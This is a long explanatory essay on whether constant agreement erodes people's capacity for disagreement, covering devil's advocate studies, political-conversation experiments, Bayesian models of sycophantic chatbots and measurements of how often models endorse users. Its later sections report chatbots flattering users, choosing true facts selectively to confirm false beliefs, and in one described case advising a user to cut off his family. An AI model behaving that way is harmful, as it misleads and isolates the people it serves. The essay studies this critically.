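A sincere objection carries information that an assigned one lacks. Suppose a manager is 80 per cent sure that a decision is right, and thinks that a particular colleague would object to 20 per cent of right decisions and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If the colleague objects, her confidence should fall to about 57 per cent, even before she hears the reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every decision, right or wrong, so she should remain 80 per cent sure unless the arguments themselves change her mind.

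This explanation fits devil's advocates whose real opinion is unknown, but it doesn't easily explain why the one known to believe her own arguments didn't help, since her disagreement was as informative as the authentic dissenter's. Nemeth thinks that people treat an opponent differently once they know she is playing a part. They can't persuade her to change her mind, so there is little point in engaging with her. She also shows none of the courage of someone who disagrees with a whole group on her own account. In Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Nemeth, Nemeth compares the effect of a sincere challenge to "a smack on the head".

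These explanations came after the results, and the experiments did not test them against one another. The second experiment may also have missed a small difference between the kinds of devil's advocate.

The printed explanations of the bat-and-ball problem changed students' minds with no opponent in the room, but the students believed, correctly, that an earlier participant had given each explanation in earnest. They could also check the reasoning on the spot, and a proof is just as good if the person presenting it doesn't believe it. Sincerity probably matters more when the listener has to judge how much weight an argument deserves. Chatbots told to disagree raise the same problem.

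Nemeth allows that one form of assigned criticism comes close to real dissent. After staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and its author must then answer questions about it. Nemeth told Schlitz that doing this seriously makes people recognise the drawbacks of their own choice. This benefits the person who constructs the opposing case, whereas her experiments measured the effect on people who only listened to one.

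### When devil's advocates help and conflict hurts

Other research has found benefits from using devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that a meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk (1990), which combined the results of earlier experiments, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that groups using the technique also did better than groups that relied on expert advice without conflict. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to propose an alternative as well as find fault.

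Schwenk's conclusion is compatible with Nemeth's because he compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while she was mainly interested in how one compares with a sincere dissenter. A devil's advocate could well be better than no critic but not as good as a sincere dissenter. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that such techniques also structure the discussion, which may improve decisions even if no one feels contradicted. There is some evidence that the two kinds of dissent work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action weakened in groups that had mixed opinions and also used a devil's advocate.

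Conflict in real workplaces has a much worse record. Researchers distinguish disagreement about the work itself (task conflict) from personal animosity (relationship conflict), and they expected the first to help teams and the second to harm them. But De Dreu and Weingart found in a meta-analysis that even task conflict was associated with worse performance. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring that figure gives about 0.05, so differences in task conflict accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the differences in performance.

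De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, revisited the question with 116 studies of 8,880 groups and did not find a strong negative relationship between task conflict and performance. The relationship was more favourable in top management teams, and in studies that measured decision quality or financial results rather than overall performance. It was also more favourable where disagreement about the work had little connection with personal conflict. This suggests that an argument about a budget can be useful if it does not become an argument about the people who drew it up.

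The most recent of these meta-analyses, *The paradox of team conflict revisited* by Yuan, Yin and Sun, is less encouraging. It also included process conflict, which is about who should do what, and status conflict, which is about rank. All four types were associated with worse team outcomes, according to UIC Business' *The Myth of Productive Conflict*.

Correlations like these don't establish causation. A failing team has more to argue about, and members who know their team failed may remember more quarrels. Colleagues also have to keep working together after an argument, whereas the students on the selection committee could disagree for 26 minutes and never meet again. The link between personal conflict and poor results is a problem for Perry's argument, as were the student experiments on hostile criticism, because friction between friends is usually about something one of them did.

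None of these researchers tested whether people who meet less dissent become worse at using it. The selection committee sessions took about 100 minutes, including the reading and the questionnaires. Members of the groups that agreed learned fewer facts from one another, but nobody observed how they behaved in their next disagreement. To find out, researchers would have to keep some people in agreeable company for weeks, give others regular opposition, and then compare how the two groups respond to the same sincere dissenter.

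## Studies of whether practice builds tolerance of disagreement

Nobody seems to have run that experiment with human company. The closest research is on political conversation, because people differ greatly in how often they talk to someone who votes differently. Most of it comes from the United States, where supporters of the two main parties have come to dislike each other more, which researchers call affective polarization.

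Tolerance of disagreement can mean being willing to hear an opposing view, thinking well of the person who holds it, or learning from what that person says. These can occur separately. A woman may be fond of her conservative father-in-law but change the subject whenever he mentions taxes. A journalist may regularly read the other side's newspapers and learn from them but despise their writers. Perry worries mainly about willingness to listen and learning, which make up the capacity for disagreement, but many of the experiments measured regard for the other person.

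### Friends who disagree

In *Cross-Cutting Social Networks* (2002), the political scientist Diana Mutz used national survey data to test whether Americans benefit from talking politics with people who disagree with them. Those whose acquaintances disagreed with them more knew more of the reasons behind opposing views. They were also more politically tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups they disliked.

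This pattern could arise because practice builds tolerance or because intolerant people tend to drop friends who disagree with them. Suppose that 100 people are tolerant, 100 are intolerant, and none of them ever changes. If 80 of the tolerant people and 40 of the intolerant people keep a friend who disagrees with them, then 67 per cent of those with such a friend will be tolerant, compared with 25 per cent of those without one. A survey would show a strong correlation even though practice had no effect. Mutz also used experiments to check whether disagreement causes tolerance, but a short experiment is a poor test of what years of conversation with a friend do.

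In *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, Mutz (2025) compares her 1996 survey of Americans' political conversations with a 2020 survey that put the same questions to a new sample. Respondents named up to three people they talked politics with and described those people's views. The average number of people named rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share of respondents who named nobody fell from 24 to 13 per cent. Almost all the added people shared the respondent's views, while the number who disagreed hardly changed. Political tolerance still fell by about 9 per cent on a four-point scale, which Mutz calls a relatively small decline.

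Tolerance did not hold steady, as it should have if it depended only on practice with opponents. When Mutz counted opposing and like-minded acquaintances separately, the number of like-minded ones better predicted tolerance, and people with more of them were less tolerant. She now writes that her earlier emphasis on opposing discussion "appears to have been misplaced" and that the balance between opposing and like-minded discussion seems to matter. Respondents in 2020 could give many more reasons for their own positions than respondents in 1996 could, but hardly any more for opposing positions.

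Mutz's earlier view implies that an agreeable assistant would do harm only by replacing people who disagree with its users. Her later view implies that the extra agreement might make users less tolerant even if they kept every friend who argues with them. But her data can't establish that agreement makes people less tolerant. She points out that intolerant people may surround themselves with like-minded friends, and much else changed in American politics between 1996 and 2020. She mostly blames political leaders for the decline in support for democratic norms. Only 2 per cent of the people respondents named in 2020 came from social media or other online sources, so the change was mostly in conversations with people they knew offline.

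### Avoiding opponents and expecting the worst

Many people will give up a chance at a larger prize to avoid reading opposing views. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal and entered them in a draw for $10. Participants could stay in that draw by reading eight arguments against their own position, or switch to a draw for $7 and read eight arguments in its favour. Sixty-three per cent switched. In a repeat with 245 people, 62 per cent switched, and supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage were about equally likely to do so.

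If one entrant in 200 won, the chance at an extra $3 that participants gave up was worth only 1.5 cents on average. The researchers didn't tell participants their odds, and some people may have ignored the prize. Frimer and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a control condition with texts that neither supported nor opposed the participants' beliefs.

In another of their studies, people on both sides expected that hearing from an opponent would take effort, frustrate them and damage the relationship. *Misplaced Divides?* (Wald, Kardas and Epley, 2024) tested whether conversations with opponents go as badly as people expect. In one experiment, 198 people in Chicago gave their opinions on nine subjects, including abortion, gun control and belief in God. The researchers paired them for ten-minute conversations and told most of them beforehand whether their partner agreed with them. Participants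 rated how much enjoyment, awkwardness, learning and hostility they expected, then rated the conversation on the same measures afterwards.

After talking, people whose partner disagreed with them rated the conversation 1.80 standard deviations higher than they had expected to, and people whose partner agreed rated it 0.65 higher. The two groups' final ratings were about equal.

In another experiment, half of the 216 participants talked with a partner by video. The others recorded a statement of their opinion and watched their partner's recording. The table gives their average ratings, from 0 to 10, of how connected they felt to their partner.

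| What participants did | Expected connection | Connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with someone who agreed | 5.90 | 7.43 |
| Watched someone who agreed | 6.05 | 6.81 |
| Talked with someone who disagreed | 3.63 | 6.65 |
| Watched someone who disagreed | 3.58 | 3.96 |

Participants expected a conversation to go about as well as a recording, but with someone who disagreed with them, the conversation turned out much better. Wald and colleagues think people underestimate how much common ground a conversation will reveal and how much the back-and-forth will draw them together.

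They also explain that the mistake persists because people who avoid talking to opponents never discover that they were too pessimistic. Lack of practice could therefore matter even if no skill fades. Someone who took every quarrel to an assistant might keep dreading a conversation with a friend that would have gone quite well.

However, the participants in Chicago were 42 years old on average, and decades of ordinary disagreement had not corrected their expectations. Wald and colleagues suggest that people may seldom discuss such subjects with strangers, or may forget how well those conversations went. If they forget, the benefit of one good conversation won't last long.

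The conversations were also gentle. Participants could rule out subjects, and 94 of the 198 ruled out at least one. Research assistants watched the recordings and rated the disagreement partners expressed on a scale from 0 to 5. Where partners held opposing views, expressed disagreement averaged 1.49, compared with 3.22 for expressed agreement. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that strangers who know researchers are watching will probably restrain themselves, and that arguing about politics with family or friends day after day is not always enjoyable. Perry's concept of social friction also includes those arguments.

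### Warmth after a single conversation

A short conversation can make people think better of political opponents, though disagreement may contribute little to this effect. Rossiter and Carlson cite randomised experiments in which conversations across party lines, whether in person, online or by video, reduced dislike. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, 478 Democrats and Republicans spent about 12 minutes on video calls discussing their idea of a perfect day with a supporter of the other party, but the researchers told only some of them which party their partner supported.

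Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel about a group (effect size 0.34). The difference had disappeared three months later.

The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer towards opponents (d = 0.41), but neither political topic had a significant effect on warmth. People who discussed what they liked about their own party felt less listened to (d = −0.67).

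People's feelings about opponents and their attitudes toward talking with them did not change together. In the first experiment, people who knew they had discussed a perfect day with an opponent liked opponents more but were no more open to talking politics with them. In the second, people who had discussed the other party's flaws thought conversations across party lines were more important (d = 0.37), but they did not like opponents significantly more or say they intended to engage with them more. When Santoro and Broockman listened to some of these conversations, they often heard people accept criticisms of their own party, so even the topic that looked most likely to start an argument often led to agreement.

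*Bridging the divide*, published by CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, describes an experiment with a longer-lasting effect. A conversation with a supporter of another party reduced dislike for at least three months. Participants had expected these conversations to be uncomfortable, but enjoyed them as much as conversations with their own side. They learned slightly less from them, as they had expected. This suggests that enjoying a disagreement is not a reliable sign of having learned from it.

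These participants all had a single conversation, but political activists who visit voters have many, and some of the people they try to persuade will object. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman use evidence from three campaigns to argue that this work can make activists less hostile to the other side, because it lets them hear how voters see things. This is closer to the practice Perry has in mind, but the benefit is again in how people regard their opponents, and activists who become less hostile to voters may still be bad at taking criticism from a friend.

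### Reading opposing views without talking

Repeated exposure to opponents can also have the opposite effect, at least on opinions. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

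Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who did not. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change could easily be due to chance. Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly. Only 53 people did so, and the estimate attributes the whole effect to them, so it is right only if the messages had no effect on people who read them less carefully.

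The researchers could not identify what caused the shift. They suggest that hostility to political elites may have made it worse, since the messages came from prominent people, and they did not rule out that reading more about politics of any kind had the same effect. They measured opinions about policy, so the Republicans could have moved to the right without becoming any less willing to listen to a Democratic neighbour. The participants also could not expect an answer from the account, like the people in Wald's experiment who watched an opponent's recording and felt hardly any more connected than they had expected.

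Later experiments make the backfire look less general. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* contrasts it with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced dislike of opponents. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 presidential election. The users saw more content from opposing sources and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and how extreme their views were.

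That result is some evidence against the idea that too much agreement makes people intolerant, but it isn't decisive. Political news was only a small part of what users saw, and a post from a like-minded stranger probably has less influence than a friend who agrees over dinner. An assistant that answers the user personally is somewhere between the two.

### Training and the missing test of loss

People who teach disagreement tend to believe that practice helps. Julia Minson, who studies conversations between people with opposing views at the Harvard Kennedy School, recommends starting with small daily disagreements. In Harvard EdCast's *How to Disagree Better* (2026), she says that this "makes you more able to come up with the words" when an important one comes up. The fear that agreeable assistants will make people worse at disagreement, by giving them less practice, rests on the same assumption.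 The assumption is plausible, but Minson offers it as a belief.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue either for their own side or for the opposite side, in a debate or in writing, while other participants judged how well they did. Defending the opposite side reduced hostility to opponents and ideological polarization. The benefit went to the person who had to construct the opposing case, as with the investment memos that Nemeth praises. Someone could do this exercise alone, without hearing objections from anyone else.

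In *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, Moin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 320 delegates from 86 countries could learn to listen attentively and without judgement to someone they disagreed with. They expected good listening to make the speaker less defensive and bring the two people closer. If they are right, how well someone copes with disagreement depends partly on how well the other person listens, and more practice at being contradicted by bad listeners might achieve very little.

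Even the longer studies involve little practice. In *Perspective taking through model building*, 636 students at two American universities mapped out the reasoning behind opposing views in three assignments during a semester. The researchers compared their scores on measures of open-mindedness with those of other students, which tells us about their attitudes but not how they react when a classmate says they are wrong. Gamba and colleagues followed their participants for two to six weeks, and Santoro and Broockman for three months, whereas fears about assistants concern habits that form over years.

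Even lasting gains from training would not prove that people get worse at handling disagreement when they stop practising. None of these experiments tested this by reducing the amount of disagreement in people's lives.

The case for practice therefore rests on narrower findings that a conversation with an opponent can go better than people feared and can make them warmer towards the other side, sometimes for months. Neither finding shows that frequent disagreement makes people better at learning from it. The closest thing to a measured loss is the fall in political tolerance between 1996 and 2020, but Americans were talking to about as many political opponents as before.

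## Mathematical models of a person who is always agreed with

Researchers can also model how constant agreement would affect someone who reasons perfectly. If that person still becomes sure of something false, the error must come from what they hear or what they assume about its source, rather than from bad reasoning. Two groups published such models in February 2026, and in both, a sycophantic chatbot misleads the user.

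This ideal user follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for changing a belief in response to evidence. She starts with odds between two possibilities. She then works out how likely the evidence would be under each possibility and multiplies her odds by the ratio. Suppose she thinks her neighbour is equally likely to be at home or away, and knows that his lamp is on during 80 per cent of the evenings when he is home and 20 per cent of those when he is away. If she sees the lamp on, the odds that he is at home rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. But if a timer switches the lamp on every evening, the ratio is 1 and her odds stay the same. She needs to know how the evidence came about to use it properly.

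### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user trying to discover a pattern in the world. She tells a chatbot her current hypothesis, hoping for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot draws an example from her hypothesis, whereas an impartial one would draw it from the world. The user mistakes the example for an independent sample and becomes more confident in her hypothesis, and the process repeats in the next round.

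Suppose the true rule covers the 40 even numbers from 2 to 80, and the user suspects a false rule that covers only the ten multiples of eight. She initially considers the two rules equally likely. She mentions the multiples of eight, and the chatbot offers 24. If she treats 24 as a random example, its probability is 1 in 10 under her rule and 1 in 40 under the true rule, so her odds on the false rule rise by a factor of 4. After three such examples, the odds are 64 to 1, and she is more than 98 per cent sure of the false rule.

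Three examples drawn evenly from the numbers that fit the true rule would almost certainly have disproved her false one. Any even number that isn't a multiple of eight, such as 14, would disprove it, and the chance that all three examples would be multiples of eight is 1 in 64.

The user is unbiased. She doesn't want her rule to be true, doesn't ignore awkward evidence, and would drop the rule immediately if she saw a 14. The chatbot hasn't told her anything false either, since 24 fits the true rule. Her only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses its examples. If she knew that it would pick a multiple of eight whichever rule was true, she would see that 24 was equally likely under both rules, and her odds would stay even. She would learn nothing from the example, just as a manager learns nothing from a devil's advocate who objects to every decision.

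Batista and Griffiths also prove that this kind of chatbot does not change the average belief of a large group. In the example, half the users would state the false rule and half the true one. If they keep these guesses for three rounds, the first half become almost certain of the false rule, while nearly everyone in the second half sees a number that rules it out. The average confidence in the false rule is still exactly 50 per cent, whereas an impartial chatbot would have lowered it to about 1.5 per cent. An experiment that compared only average opinions before and after would show no change, even though most of the users had gone from doubt to near certainty.

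### The rule-discovery experiment

The experiment that goes with this model adapts a puzzle Peter Wason devised in 1960. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 got there eventually. People who suspect "even numbers going up by two" tend to try 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and feel confirmed. But the triple fits both rules, so the result gives them no reason to prefer their own.

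Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and changed the rule to "all three numbers are even". Everyone started with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot supplied the sequences for the second and third rounds, so participants saw only two new examples before their final answer.

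Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version chose sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 if the guess was "increases by two". The disconfirming version chose sequences that fitted the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. Another version took random sequences of even numbers from a prepared list. The default version ran the game without instructions on how to choose sequences. The table shows the results for these four groups.

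| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it liked (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Default GPT-5.1 did about as badly as the version told to confirm every guess. It raised confidence only slightly (d = 0.24), and most of the gap between it and the random version arose because confidence collapsed in the random group. Default GPT-5.1 mainly preserved confidence that people would have lost after seeing two unbiased examples.

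The results for disagreement are less clear. The disconfirming chatbot left people much less sure than the confirming one did (d = 1.04), as Batista and Griffiths had predicted in their preregistration. They had also predicted that it would help more people find the rule. 14.1 per cent found it, compared with 8.4 per cent with the confirming chatbot, but that difference could easily be due to chance. More people found the rule with the disconfirming chatbot than with the default one, a difference that was only just significant on a one-sided test.

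Random examples worked best, perhaps because they did not depend on the participant's guess. A chatbot that tries to contradict a guess still bases its examples on that guess, just as one that tries to confirm it does. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "increases by two", but it still goes up in equal steps, so a participant could switch to a slightly broader rule that was also wrong. A random sequence can refute several wrong rules at once. If this explanation is right, users of a sycophantic assistant lack impartial information, and an assistant that always objected would be a poor source of it.

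A fifth version enthusiastically praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, twice the share in the default group. With about 100 people in each group, this difference may also be due to chance, but there is no sign that praise alone made people worse at the puzzle. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the tone.

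More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. Those who quit may have been the most confused. Dropout can't explain the main result, because even if the discovery figures left out the same 16.1 per cent of the random group, and none of those missing people would have found the rule, about 25 per cent of the group would still have succeeded. A more serious limitation is that the median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a number puzzle with nothing at stake. Batista and Griffiths note that beliefs about politics or social life may be harder to shift, or that chatbots may be even more careful not to give offence about them.

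### A conversation of a hundred rounds

The other model was motivated by cases of people who came to believe outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300.

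In the simulation, a user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In this example, the correct answer is that they are safe. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, which can be thought of as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
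3. The chatbot chooses what to report. When it is impartial, it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, true or false.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply in any one round. Chandra and colleagues tried eleven rates from 0 to 100 per cent and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted how many users ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer.

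Each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, because a fact that favours one answer is 1.5 times as likely if that answer is true. One supportive reply takes her from 50 to 60 per cent, and a second takes her to 69. She is now more likely to repeat the opinion, so the chatbot is more likely to support it again. Once she has received twelve more supportive replies than opposing ones, she is over 99 per cent sure. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than one user in 100 would ever become this sure of the false answer. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the users end up convinced of the false answer and half of the true one, because nothing in the conversation depends on which is true.

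Chatbots that make things up can mislead people without flattering them, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated one that made random claims instead of agreeable ones. It convinced fewer users of the false answer than the agreeable chatbot did at every rate above zero. Random claims sometimes push a user back towards doubt, whereas agreeable ones strengthen the opinion she is already forming.

Even a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent produced significantly more false convictions than an impartial one, but the count includes users who reached 99 per cent confidence in the false belief and later recovered. At that rate, 54 per cent of the replies to a firmly mistaken user still favour the truth, so she would tend to drift back. On these numbers, the replies sustain a false conviction only when the sycophancy rate is above about 17 per cent.

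Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 per cent as a realistic rate, based on measurements by Fanous and colleagues. That is probably too high, because models go along with users more often than they mislead them. In the same measurements, which Batista and Griffiths also cite, models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases.

### True facts and suspicious users

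In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, stopping a sycophantic chatbot from inventing things was only a partial remedy. A chatbot that could report only true facts, but could choose which ones, convinced fewer users of the false answer than one that could make things up. The number it convinced still rose with the sycophancy rate.

A fully sycophantic chatbot can keep moving a user in the wrong direction without lying, because it can choose which true facts to tell her. When she says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot has two facts to choose from, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one supports her. An impartial chatbot would give her a supporting fact 40 per cent of the time. With five facts to choose from, the sycophantic chatbot would find support for her 92 per cent of the time.

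The other remedy is to warn the user. In this version she knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then uses the replies to estimate the rate and judge which answer is true. At most about 1.5 per cent of the warned users ever became convinced of the false answer, compared with up to 50 per cent of the unsuspecting ones. The risk was greatest at moderate rates of sycophancy. When the chatbot was sycophantic in most rounds, she noticed, stopped relying on it and stayed undecided, so she avoided delusion but learned very little about vaccines.

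When the remedies were combined, the chatbot that stuck to true facts misled warned users more often than the one that made things up, apparently because selective truth is harder to detect. Both rates were still very low.

The rates of delusion had to be low on average, because if a user starts with even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot works, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. Ideal reasoners can be deluded, as the paper's title states, but large numbers of them are deluded only if they believe that a sycophantic chatbot is impartial. The user in the example with the multiples of eight makes this mistake too.

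Much therefore depends on how strongly real users suspect flattery. Chandra and colleagues point out that Torres came to suspect his chatbot and carried on anyway, as did Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. But we know about both men because things went wrong, and people whose suspicions protected them don't make the news. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) models users who expect flattery and correct for it. In this model, the amount of sycophancy matters only if it exceeds what users are used to or if they are naive about it. The paper's experiment suggests that real users discount agreement to some extent.

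The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the simulation as an upper limit on how well people could resist, so real users should do worse. That holds only for users who trust the chatbot as fully as the simulated ones do, because someone who trusts it less would become convinced more slowly than the ideal reasoner. The article also notes that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people.

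### What other people would change

The least realistic assumption in both models is that the user hears only from the chatbot. If someone believes the answer is multiples of eight, one friend mentioning the number 14 would be enough to correct them. When a single counterexample can disprove a belief, even a little outside contact would undo the effect of a great deal of agreement.

Questions like the one about vaccines are different, because no single fact settles them. Suppose the user also hears honest reports from other people, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth, and gives them the same weight as the chatbot's replies. On average, six of every ten such reports favour the truth and four oppose it, a net gain of two. A chatbot that always invents support takes away one with every reply. Once she is firmly wrong, she needs more than five honest reports for each chatbot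 reply to begin to recover. If the chatbot is limited to true facts, two are enough. By these figures, a person who asks an assistant about a quarrel once and then talks to several friends is fairly safe, but a person who consults it every evening and mentions the quarrel to a friend once a week is not. Torres had cut himself off from his family, so the assumption that the user hears only from the chatbot was true in his case.

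*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model from physics. It measures the pressure on a user's belief by multiplying how strongly the chatbot echoes her by how much she enjoys flattery. Below a certain threshold, her scepticism pulls her back towards the middle. Above it, she settles into one of two extreme views, and a slight initial leaning can decide which. Strong, genuine evidence from outside can still reverse a false belief, but this is harder when the chatbot picks true facts to suit her. Because the two quantities are multiplied, a user who doesn't care for flattery stays below the threshold even with a very sycophantic chatbot. Nobody has measured either quantity in real people, so we can't use the model to tell who is above the threshold.

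In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti object that earlier models leave out other people. They simulate a network of 1,000 people, each of whom talks to a chatbot and drifts towards their neighbours' views. Contact with neighbours wasn't enough to correct the network's delusion. The network recovered when a small number of well-connected people learned the truth and passed it on.

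This fits the experiments with children, in which partners who shared a mistake had no differing view to correct each other with. But the network's recovery follows partly from the model's assumption that informed people move steadily towards the truth and ignore what everyone else thinks. The formula for recovery time also works poorly where people's contacts mostly know one another, as they do in many circles of friends. Friends can flatter too. Chandra and colleagues mention research on teenagers who repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

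Users can also check answers, but most people probably look harder at those that surprise them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that this habit can produce sycophancy even when agreement earns the company no reward. In their model, a company wants its assistant to seem as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best with an assistant that exaggerates, because a well-informed source's answers differ more from what the user already thought. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best by making at least some answers sycophantic, because users are less likely to check answers near their own view, which are the ones that mislead users in the other models.

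None of these models includes the loss that worries Perry most. The ideal user weighs an objection by the same rule however long the chatbot has agreed with her, but an objection lowers her confidence less once she is nearly certain. Before she talked to the chatbot, one opposing fact would have lowered it from 50 per cent to 40. After twelve confirmations, the same fact lowers it from 99.2 per cent to 98.9. A friend who argued with her would hardly see her change her mind and might conclude that she could no longer take criticism, when only her opinion of vaccines had changed. To find out which had happened, a researcher would have to contradict her about something she had never discussed with the chatbot.

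## Usage records and surveys of agreeable assistants

In the simulations, the damage depended on how often the chatbot agreed with the user and how often she heard from anyone else. Researchers have used thousands of requests for advice to measure how often real assistants agree. They know much less about how assistants affect contact with other people, because surveys and chat records show that someone talked to a chatbot but not whom they would have talked to otherwise.

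### How often models endorse what users do

The best-known measurements come from the first study in the Science article by Cheng and colleagues, who gave eleven models 11,587 prompts from three collections:

- 3,027 open requests for personal advice, each with a human reply for comparison. Most of these replies were the most upvoted comments on Reddit, and professional advice columnists wrote 39 of them.
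- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum that rules on quarrels. In every case the top comment had ruled that the poster was in the wrong.
- 6,560 sentences in which people on an advice forum mention something potentially harmful that they have done or might do, such as lying about when they sent some documents.

For the first and third collections, GPT-4o classed each reply as openly endorsing the user's action, openly objecting to it, implicitly endorsing it or neutral. The endorsement rate is the share of open endorsements among all open endorsements and objections. It excludes the other replies because human checkers could not reliably tell implied endorsement from neutrality. Two trained students agreed on 84 per cent of replies when they only had to separate endorsement from objection, but on 49 per cent when they used all four categories. For the Reddit posts, the models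 had to answer with one of the forum's two verdicts.

| Prompts | Endorsement by humans | Average endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Open requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Posts the forum had ruled against | 0%, because of how the researchers chose them | 51% |
| Harmful actions | Not measured | 47% |

According to the article's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points. If it were a relative increase, the models would have affirmed users on about 58 per cent of the open requests, but they averaged 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate. The 49 seems to be the average of the figures for the three collections, 48, 51 and 47. If so, it includes a collection that had no human rate for comparison.

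### The missing objections

The endorsement rate also overstates how enthusiastic assistants are, because it leaves out the large majority of replies. An appendix to the earlier version of the article by Cheng and colleagues gives the counts behind the rate. The totals for all eleven models show how the models answered open requests for advice.

| Reply | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly endorsed the action | 12% | 25% |
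| Openly objected to it | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 68% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as the human advisers did, but objected only a sixth as often. The second difference matters more for Perry's argument. A small model from the French company Mistral openly endorsed 11 per cent of users, slightly fewer than the humans did, but it too objected to only 3 per cent. Some of the replies in the last row also imply approval, such as a list of tips that takes the longboarder's wish to be fearless as given.

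The human advisers were mostly strangers whose comments other strangers had voted to the top, and those voters may favor blunt replies. One person asked readers to hear them out about their feelings for a younger colleague, and the human reply began "It sounds bad because it's bad." A friend would probably have been gentler, so assistants and friends may differ less than these counts suggest.

### Siding with whoever is speaking

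The 51 per cent rate for the Reddit quarrels shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not that they favoured the user, since choosing verdicts at random would also clear half of the posters. When Cheng and colleagues let the models reply freely, the average endorsement rate was 56 per cent. Some individual replies do look like flattery. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The forum blamed the poster, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

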